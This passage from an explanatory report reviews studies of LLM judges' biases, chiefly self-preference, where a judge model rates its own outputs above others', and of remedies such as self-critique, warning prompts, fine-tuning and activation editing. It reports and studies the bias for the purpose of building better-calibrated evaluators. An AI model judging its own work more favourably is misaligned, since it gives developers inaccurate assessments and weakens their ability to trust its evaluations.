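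Evidence is mixed on whether prompting a judge to look for its own biases helps. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models criticise their first verdicts and then decide again. Results improved in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. With Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on answers with added fake citations rose from 78.8% to 84.4%, and a warning before the first verdict raised it to 90.6%. But self-preference was not among the seven biases tested. The researchers also checked whether the model was more lenient towards a verdict described as its own, and accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points. Since explicit labels of authorship also had little effect in the self-attribution study, this check does not rule out a bias that arises when the text being judged appears in the model's own turn.

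Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tested remedies for self-preference on news summaries judged by Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt warning about the bias corrected none of the votes in which the model had wrongly preferred its own summary. Further training on examples of the bias corrected 49% of them. Editing the model's internal activations corrected up to 97%, but the edits that achieved this also overturned 47% to 93% of the votes in which the model had rightly preferred its own summary. A developer who counted only corrected votes would have missed these new errors.

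Yang and colleagues had more success with a structured prompt that makes the judge compare two responses on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately. It reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. One model's 70% reduction accounts for much of that average, and all four models remained biased.

None of these prompts makes the judge independent or guarantees that a correction will carry over to the next model. They may still produce a judge that saves more human labels. A developer can check this by measuring how well the judge's scores correlate with human labels, rather than how often the two agree. Any change to the prompt, format or panel creates a new judge with its own errors. Before using it, the developer has to have it score the 500 labelled responses, which requires no new human labels, and recalculate the correction.
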